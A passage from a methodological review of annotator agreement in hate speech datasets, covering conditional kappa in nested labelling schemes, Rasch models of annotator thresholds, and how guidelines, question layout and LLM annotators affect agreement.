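| United States | 0.64 | 0.39 | 137 |

The kappa for violence averaged only 0.49 and was lower than the kappa for the first question in all four country samples. These values are unstable because violent tweets are rare. In the randomly drawn part of the US sample, only two of 52 hateful tweets were violent. If two annotators each label five of the 137 US tweets violent, kappa is 0.38 when their choices overlap on two tweets and 0.58 when they overlap on three.

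Because annotators agreed most about extreme hate speech, the paper predicts that moderators will make especially few errors on it. The kappa for violence only weakly supports this prediction. It measures how well two people agree on which tweets are violent after others have judged the tweets hateful, but a moderator has to make both judgments.

### Conditional agreement on 100 comments

A constructed example shows what conditional agreement leaves out. Two annotators read 100 comments and answer the question about violence whenever they see hate.

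| First annotator | Second: not hate | Second: non-violent hate | Second: violent hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hate | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Non-violent hate | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Violent hate | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Of 100 comments, both annotators label 30 as hateful, and each labels another 10 that the other does not. Each annotator therefore labels 40 comments as hateful, so chance agreement on hate is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. They agree on 80 comments, which gives a binary kappa of (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58.

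The two annotators agree about violence on 26 of the 30 comments that both labelled as hate. Each calls 12 of the 30 violent, so chance agreement is again 0.52, and conditional kappa is (0.867 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.72. With three classes, "not hate", "non-violent" and "violent", they agree on 76 of the 100 comments. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.28² + 0.12² = 0.453, and kappa is 0.56.

The agreement score of 0.72 for violence leaves out 20 of the 50 comments that at least one annotator flagged, and these are the ones the annotators found hardest to agree on. A paper that reported only this score and the 0.58 for hate would give the misleading impression that agreement improves from hate to violence.

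Leaving those comments out can also make agreement on violence look worse than it is. In the example, whoever flagged a disputed comment always called it non-violent. The right-hand column below shows the results if they had called all 20 violent instead.

| What kappa measures | Disputed comments non-violent | Disputed comments violent |
|---|---|---|
| Hate or not, 100 comments | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Violent or not, 30 shared comments | 0.72 | 0.72 |
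| Three classes, 100 comments | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Violent hate or anything else, 100 comments | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Only the last row shows the difference between the two cases. In the first, the annotators agree very well on which comments are violent hate and disagree only about milder ones. In the second, each annotator labels 22 comments as violent, but only ten comments get that label from both. Conditional kappa is 0.72 in both cases, and even the three-class kappa is nearly the same, because it weights all disagreements equally.

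Real data probably lie between these extremes. When annotators rated every Slovenian, Italian and English comment on a four-level scale, alpha was similar for "violent or not" and "acceptable or not".

### Punjabi songs: every segment counts

Annotators of *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* first decided whether a song segment was toxic and, if it was, ticked one or more of eight categories. They had to enter "no" for every category on non-toxic segments, so the category kappas cover all 158 segments that the four annotators shared. Kappa was 0.84 for profanity, 0.75 for drug references, 0.67 for misogyny, 0.64 for violence and 0.50 for gang references, compared with 0.65 for toxicity itself.

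Annotators ticked profanity only for toxic segments, but agreement can still be higher on profanity than on toxicity because they seldom disagreed about whether segments with swearing were toxic. This resembles the left-hand column of the constructed example. Agreement on violence is about the same as on toxicity, which is unsurprising because 76% of the toxic segments in the full dataset contain violence. The violence category covers any lyric about killing or shooting, so it is much broader than calls for violence.

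For casteism, kappa was −0.0016, which the paper describes as "poor" agreement while cautioning that the category was very rare. If no two annotators ever tick a category for the same segment, Fleiss' kappa equals −p / (1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels. A result of −0.0016 therefore requires exactly one positive label among the 632. Since only one annotator heard casteism, in one segment, the result doesn't show how clear the category is.

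### Types of sexism in short videos

*Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube Shorts. Two teams of three experienced annotators decided whether each video was sexist and, if so, which one or more of four types of sexism it contained. On the YouTube videos, Fleiss' kappa for whether a video was sexist was between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the team and on whether its members had the transcript, the audio or the whole video. The table shows the results for the whole video.

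| YouTube Shorts | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Discrimination against LGBTQ+ people | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Denying inequality or rejecting feminism | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Stereotypes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Objectification | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Both teams agreed less on every type than on whether the video was sexist. De Grazia and colleagues also cite the same pattern in a collection of 15,000 memes, where kappa was 0.58 for misogyny and 0.34 for its four types.

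They do not state whether the kappas for types cover all the videos or only the sexist ones. Suppose two annotators agree perfectly that half the videos are sexist, and each ticks "stereotypes" for half of those. If they disagree about stereotypes in 30% of the sexist videos, kappa is 0.40 on the sexist videos alone. On all the videos it is 0.60, because both annotators leave "stereotypes" unticked for every non-sexist video. If the published figures cover every video, agreement on types among sexist videos could be considerably lower than the kappas in the table.

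### Scoring several labels at once

When annotators can tick several types, a researcher also needs a rule for partial matches, such as when one annotator ticks "stereotypes" and "objectification" for a video and another ticks only "stereotypes".

De Grazia and colleagues, like the Punjabi team, treat each type as a separate yes-or-no question with its own kappa. The two annotators then agree on three of the four types. Separate kappas show which types cause disagreement, but they are unstable for rare types, and those types can be the main reason an average over all types is low.

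Treating every combination of ticks as its own class is much stricter. The two annotators then disagree completely, just as they would if one had ticked "stereotypes" and the other "discrimination". Krippendorff's alpha can count this as partial disagreement, because the researcher chooses the distance between sets of labels. If that distance is one minus the share of ticked labels that both annotators chose, the two answers are 0.5 apart.

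A single kappa for a question with several labels therefore means little unless the paper explains the scoring. *When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for seven possible intentions behind hateful tweets and 0.79 for eight possible harms, but does not explain how sets of labels were compared. Both figures are also, by design, conditional on hate having been found. The three annotators had collected the posts themselves, looking for hate speech, so they had little reason to disagree about whether a post was hateful. The paper gives the number of posts as 3,296 in one place and 2,408 in another.

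### Agreement on the target

Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, state that their later figures are conditional. They studied Reddit threads from banned forums. Annotators first decided whether a comment inappropriately targeted a person or group, then named the category of target. Three experts, the authors themselves, labelled 248 comments and titles. Crowdworkers labelled a larger set, with five people per thread. The table gives Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of annotators.

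| | Experts | Crowdworkers | Average number per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting or not, all comments | 0.58 | 0.36 | 134 |
| *If both annotators saw targeting:* | | | |
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | 0.73 | 0.58 | 16 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.68 | 0.56 | 33 |
| Disability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 21 |
| Political affiliation | 0.62 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Gender | 0.57 | 0.42 | 24 |
| Famous individual | 0.45 | 0.46 | 9 |
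| Other target | 0.11 | 0.26 | 26 |

Once two people agreed that a comment targeted someone, they usually agreed fairly well on who it was. Agreement was lowest for "other target", probably because annotators had no shared idea of what belonged in it. When the experts reviewed the comments they had all placed there, they found targets such as body image, addiction and poverty. The highest value, 0.92 for age, is not in the table because it depends on about four comments per expert.

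In the published counts for the experts, both members of a pair flagged 105 to 113 comments as targeting, depending on the pair, and only one member flagged another 49 to 55. The conditional kappas for targets therefore leave out about a third of the comments that at least one of the two had flagged.

By a rough calculation, kappa for sexual orientation over all 248 comments would fall from 0.68 to about 0.55, slightly below the 0.58 for targeting itself, if the experts ticked this category as often in disputed comments as in shared ones. It would rise to about 0.74 if they ticked it only in shared comments. The second case is plausible for comments with an obvious slur, but the experts also disagreed about slurs. The title "Me during fag pride month", for example, might be an attack or a gay person's joke about themselves.

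### A Bangla corpus with one published kappa

An earlier corpus, *BD-SHS* (Romim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), could have allowed a direct comparison of target and type. It contains 50,281 Bangla comments labelled at three levels. Annotators decided first whether a comment was hate speech, then whom it targeted (a man, a woman, an individual of unclear gender or a group), and finally whether it contained slander, an attack on religion or gender, or a call to violence. They could choose several answers at the second and third levels.

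The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.658 for the first level only. It gives no agreement figure for the target or the type, so it does not show whether annotators recognised calls to violence consistently, although 7,232 comments in the corpus have that label.

About 48% of the comments were ultimately labelled hate speech. If a similar share of the individual annotators' labels were hate speech, the kappa implies that the three annotators disagreed on about a quarter of all comments. If half of those comments became hate speech by two votes to one, more than 6,000 of the 24,156 hateful comments had an annotator who saw nothing hateful in them. In a strictly nested scheme, that annotator would not label the target or the type.

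A trial on 1,000 comments gives some indirect evidence about the third level. Romim and colleagues had planned a category for attacks on physical disability, but they dropped it because such comments were often impossible to tell from slander. A word like "lunatics" could be either. They added a category for calls to violence after seeing many in the trial, and they had no such difficulty with these. This suggests that calls to violence were easy to recognise, but it doesn't show that annotators would agree on each one.

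### Whether target and violence are easier than type

Targets seem somewhat easier to agree on than types of hostility. For target categories with at least 14 comments per expert, excluding "other", the Reddit experts' conditional kappas were between 0.57 and 0.73. For types, the kappas were 0.30 to 0.73 in the YouTube videos and 0.34 in the memes, and non-sexist items may have raised these figures. The Maltese annotators also agreed better on the target than on the strategy. This is probably because commenters often name the group they are attacking, while a reader has to interpret whether a remark is a stereotype, an insult or both.

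The advantage is uncertain because no study measured agreement on target and type using the same comments, coefficient and number of possible answers. The Reddit result also depends on excluding comments where annotators disagreed about whether the comment targeted anyone.

The evidence on violence is more mixed. The Twitter average of 0.67 across languages is higher than most of the values for types, but the 0.49 across country samples is not. Both figures cover only tweets that had already passed a majority vote. The Twitter definition limited violent hate to explicit calls for physical harm, extermination or direct threats. A scheme that included hints or approval of past violence would probably get lower agreement.

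### What to report for a nested scheme

A paper on a nested scheme should report agreement for each level, the number of items used to calculate each value, and how many of those items received each label. In the constructed example, kappa is 0.58 for hate on 100 comments and 0.72 for violence on 30 comments, of which each annotator called 12 violent. Readers can see from the item counts that the second value is conditional, and from the label counts whether it depends on only a few cases.

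The paper should also report agreement over the whole path, from the first question to the final label. A kappa for all the final classes together, 0.56 in the example, combines disagreements about hate with disagreements about violence. It suits someone who wants to use the complete set of labels. Someone who wants to find violent hate needs the kappa for that class against everything else. As with an intensity grade that depends on a "yes", a value calculated on all items includes any disagreement about the first question, so the paper should report it alongside the conditional value, not instead of it.

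Researchers can calculate agreement over the whole path only if they have later answers for disputed items. The simplest way to get these is to let each annotator follow their own path to the end and to keep every answer. If a second group handles the later questions, as in the Twitter data, that group could also label the tweets that only one of the first three annotators called hateful. This would take some extra work, but would show whether annotators miss violent tweets at the first question or disagree only about milder ones.

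## German refugee tweets: personal thresholds, definitions and instructions

If annotators have different thresholds for hate speech, a finer scale may not improve agreement, because they will probably use the scale differently too. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked the same people for yes-or-no answers and for a rating from 1 to 6. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.30 for both. Detailed instructions seem to matter much more than the number of levels. In a later experiment with a binary label, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 for annotators who had full guidelines and 0.20 for those who relied on their own opinion.

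### Twenty tweets and three questions

Ross and colleagues collected German tweets from early 2016 with hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. They removed replies, duplicates and anything hard to understand, which left 541 of 13,766 tweets. Six researchers labelled these in rotating pairs, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.38. When they discussed the results, they found that existing definitions were ambiguous. For example, the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but it may not be hate speech.

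They then ran an online survey with 20 tweets and randomly assigned its 56 participants to two groups. One group saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other saw no definition. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Definition (25 people) | No definition (31 people) |
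|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets they would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Mean offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. The paper shows the six values only in a chart, but reports that the definition did not consistently raise them. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, attribute the 0.29 to showing people the definition. That reading is hard to support, because 0.29 is the highest of the six values and agreement was also low without a definition.

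In the group without a definition, an alpha in this range means that two participants gave different answers to the hate speech question on 34% to 39% of tweets. If they had answered at random with the same share of "yes", they would have differed on 48%.

Agreement was no higher on the six-point scale, even though alpha can count a 4 and a 5 as only a small disagreement. Ross and colleagues still suggest treating hatefulness as a matter of degree, by collecting several labels per tweet and averaging them. They acknowledge that averaging does not make the original labels more reliable.

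The definition most clearly affected banning. Participants who saw it wanted to ban almost twice as many tweets, and they answered the first two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. But the text came from Twitter's own rules and began "You may not", so participants also learned from it that anything matching the definition was already banned. The second question may therefore have seemed to repeat the first.

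### Similar groups, different individuals

Ross and colleagues compared the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech. The two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895, so the groups largely agreed on which tweets were worst, although their members often disagreed with each other.

Annotators with different thresholds could produce this pattern. Suppose four annotators rank ten tweets in the same order, from 1 (mildest) to 10 (most hostile). The first says "yes" to tweets 3 to 10, the second to tweets 5 to 10, the third to tweets 8 to 10, and the fourth only to tweet 10.

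| Tweets | "Yes" answers | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 8 and 9 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 10 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

Percent agreement is 60%. Since 45% of the answers are "yes", chance agreement is 50.5% and Fleiss' kappa is only 0.19. Yet a second group with the same four thresholds would produce the same counts, so the correlation between the groups would be 1. A six-point scale would not necessarily help these annotators agree, because the first annotator would probably give higher ratings than the fourth throughout.

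However, random mistakes could also explain the German result, because they mostly cancel out when averaged over 25 or 31 people. If all the disagreement were random, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a correlation between the groups of 0.86 for an alpha of 0.18, and 0.92 for an alpha of 0.29. The observed correlation, 0.895, is between the two. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 tweets, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.96.

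A better test would be whether the same people said "yes" more often across all the tweets. Ross and colleagues calculated each participant's share of "yes" answers but published only the group averages.

A person's threshold may also depend on the topic. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* describes a dataset of 400 assertions targeting women. Women and men judged the extreme cases consistently, but people rarely considered an assertion hateful unless they disagreed with it. Someone might therefore have a lower threshold for remarks about one group than for remarks about another.

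### Estimating thresholds with a Rasch model

Researchers can estimate each annotator's threshold and correct for it. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues did this for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Their 11,143 crowdworkers answered ten questions about each comment. The questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended a group, and whether it was hate speech.

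Rasch models come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. The version for hate speech also separates out the annotator:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − s − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an annotator picks level k on a question, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they pick the level below. The comment's hatefulness is θ. The question's difficulty is δ, which is higher for genocide than for insult because fewer comments support genocide. The annotator's threshold is s, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from level k − 1 to level k.

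Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, and the question has only two levels, with δ and τ both at 0. An annotator with a threshold of −1 has log odds of 2 and says "yes" with a probability of 88%. An annotator with a threshold of 2 has log odds of −1 and says "yes" with a probability of 27%. The two will give different answers about two times in three. This disagreement lowers an agreement coefficient, even though the Rasch model predicts it.

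The model can estimate thresholds only if annotators label some of the same comments. Otherwise, someone who often says "yes" might have a low threshold or might just have received more hateful comments. Each crowdworker therefore labelled six comments from a shared reference set and 20 ordinary comments that at least three other crowdworkers also labelled.

Collapsing does not correct for thresholds in this way. If one annotator rates a comment 2 out of 5 and another rates it 4 because of a lower threshold, a cut point at 3 turns their ratings into opposite labels. A Rasch model adjusts for the difference before anyone chooses a cut point. A moderator who needs a yes-or-no decision still has to choose a cut point, but applies it to the comment's estimated score, regardless of who labeled it.

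Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the scores, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. This figure is not comparable with an alpha because it describes scores based on about 40 answers per comment. The researchers also deliberately included many supportive and extremely hateful comments, which makes comments easier to tell apart. In addition, the model treats an annotator's ten answers as separate evidence, but an annotator who dislikes a comment may rate it harshly on every question, which would make the score seem more precise than it is.

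Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) calculated ordinary agreement on the same data in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. The same annotators agreed more on the direct question about hate speech than on the graded questions about its parts, all of which had an alpha below 0.5. However, the direct question had only three answer options, while the others had five.

The researchers also collapsed some of these scales, merging levels where this improved the fit of the Rasch model. They reduced the questions on status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two levels each, and shortened four others. Alpha rose, especially for status, dehumanisation and violence. So the Rasch approach still needed some collapsing, even though it does not depend on high agreement.

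The approach does not accommodate every annotator either. Sachdeva and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the crowdworkers, mostly through checks for erratic or careless work. They also removed people with extreme thresholds, some of whom may have held unusual views.

The model gives each annotator only one threshold, so it cannot represent someone who is strict about attacks on their own group and lenient about attacks on other groups. In a separate analysis of the corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to.

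### Detailed guidelines for a binary label

Annotators can also agree more when the number of levels stays the same. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 British crowdworkers to three groups of 20. All three groups gave binary labels to the same 200 tweets, which were difficult because earlier annotators had split two to one on every one.

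| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. It did not improve agreement over personal opinion, which fits Ross and colleagues' result. The first two groups also tended to disagree about the same tweets, so people with only a brief definition probably still relied on their own views.

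Differences in prevalence explain little of the gain. The published figures imply that chance agreement was between 0.67 and 0.71 in all three groups. If kappa had stayed at 0.20, the small rise in chance agreement would have raised percent agreement only from 74% to about 77%.

The guidelines therefore raised kappa by about 0.6. By comparison, the corrected gain in the Maltese pilot, where the groups also had different instructions, was 0.10. Merging weak and strong hate in the Italian Facebook comments added 0.07. Röttger and colleagues did not test a graded scheme, so their experiment does not show whether grading would improve agreement further once annotators have good guidelines.

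Precise wording alone does not ensure that annotators agree. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts studied the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the UK and judged whether tweets were liable to prosecution. Their average agreement was only 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law. Statutes set out general conditions but, unlike good annotation guidelines, do not give examples or explain how to decide borderline cases. However, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites work in which guidelines of different lengths led to significantly different labels, and the longer ones were not necessarily better.

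Some teams also train their annotators. The annotators for *HateDay* (2024), a Twitter dataset, practised on sets of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. The practice posts came from existing hate speech datasets, where hate speech is much more common than on Twitter as a whole, so alpha could be lower on a random sample of tweets.

### How the layout of the questions changes the labels

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the definitions constant and changed only the layout of the labelling task. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of the task, each with the same 3,000 tweets. In each version, three people judged whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

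| Layout | Tweets labelled hate speech |
|---|---|
| Both options on one screen | 26.8% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 29.6% |
| Separate screens, offensive language first | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% |

Annotators who saw both options on one screen used each label least often. Kern and colleagues suggest that some ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the options together made people focus on the difference between them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

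The layout can affect a coefficient by changing the share of positive labels. If percent agreement were 75% in every version, Fleiss' kappa would be 0.36 with 26.8% positive labels and 0.44 with 33.5%. That difference of 0.08 is about as large as the scheme's lead in each of the Maltese tests. Graded and binary schemes nearly always differ in layout, so a small difference in kappa between them could come from the layout alone.

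Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different versions, and alpha for hate speech ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. The layout probably caused only part of this disagreement, since two groups of three people would often reach different majorities even on the same form. Testing a second group with an identical layout would have shown how often this happens.

Question order also matters in nested schemes, because an early answer can influence later ones. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

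### Language models as annotators

Language models also respond strongly to instructions. For *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. Their instructions were to answer "no" if they were unsure whether a comment was hateful. The models labelled only 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference set checked by people, and missed 79% of the hateful comments.

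Models that nearly always answer "no" will agree on most comments by chance. With 1.85% positive labels, two models would agree on about 96% of them. On sarcasm, where the models shared a default answer, Fleiss' kappa was about zero. Pramanik and colleagues blame the instruction for this false impression of agreement.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 34 crowdworkers the same definitions and had them label posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech and four other categories. The models agreed with each other slightly more than the people did, with a mean alpha of 0.70 compared with 0.62. Both figures come from the combinations of annotators that agreed best, so they overstate typical agreement. Models may also agree because they were trained on similar text, in which case they could share the same mistakes.

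Changing the content of a definition can affect labels more than changing its wording. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested six concepts, including hate speech. For texts about protests, 5.0% of Claude Sonnet's labels changed when researchers repeated the task, 12.0% when they paraphrased the definition, and 47.1% when they used a different definition. The effect may be smaller for hate speech, because the researchers chose those texts at random, while the protest texts included many borderline cases.

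### Whether annotators should agree

Röttger and colleagues argue that the right level of agreement depends on what the dataset is for. They distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one set of rules, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions.

A social media company that trains software to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels. If two moderators treat the same post differently, either one of them has misapplied the policy or the policy is unclear, and the company can correct either problem. Written guidelines also make the company's definition visible, so others can criticise it. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) concludes that most existing datasets should ideally follow the prescriptive approach, because researchers built them to train software that decides whether a message is hateful.

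The case against maximising agreement is that it can hide real differences of opinion. People from the groups under attack may have no say in how hate speech is defined, and majority voting can then remove their labels. Sang and Stanton found that judgements of hate speech were related to age and personality, and want researchers to use minority labels instead of discarding them. Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators need to be consistent with themselves but need not agree with each other.

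In descriptive data, three annotators per text cannot represent the range of opinion in a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this would take dozens or even hundreds of people, and they mention a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 texts. It is also hard to tell whether an unusual label reflects a different view or a mistake.

In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers too often design labels to save time or raise agreement. They used six labels for different kinds of hostility in 40,000 tweets about immigration. Yet they trained their annotators until alpha reached at least 0.68 and had them discuss every disagreement until they settled on a final answer. Sometimes the group chose a label that no individual had given. They also published the original individual labels to preserve the differences of opinion.

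Prescriptive labels are better suited to software that has to enforce a rule, and descriptive labels to research on how people react. Random mistakes are a problem for both. Researchers can estimate how common these mistakes are by asking the same people to label some texts again, as the Slovenian project did. If annotators repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, more careful work will not remove the disagreement. Clearer rules might, but only by asking some annotators to set their own views aside.
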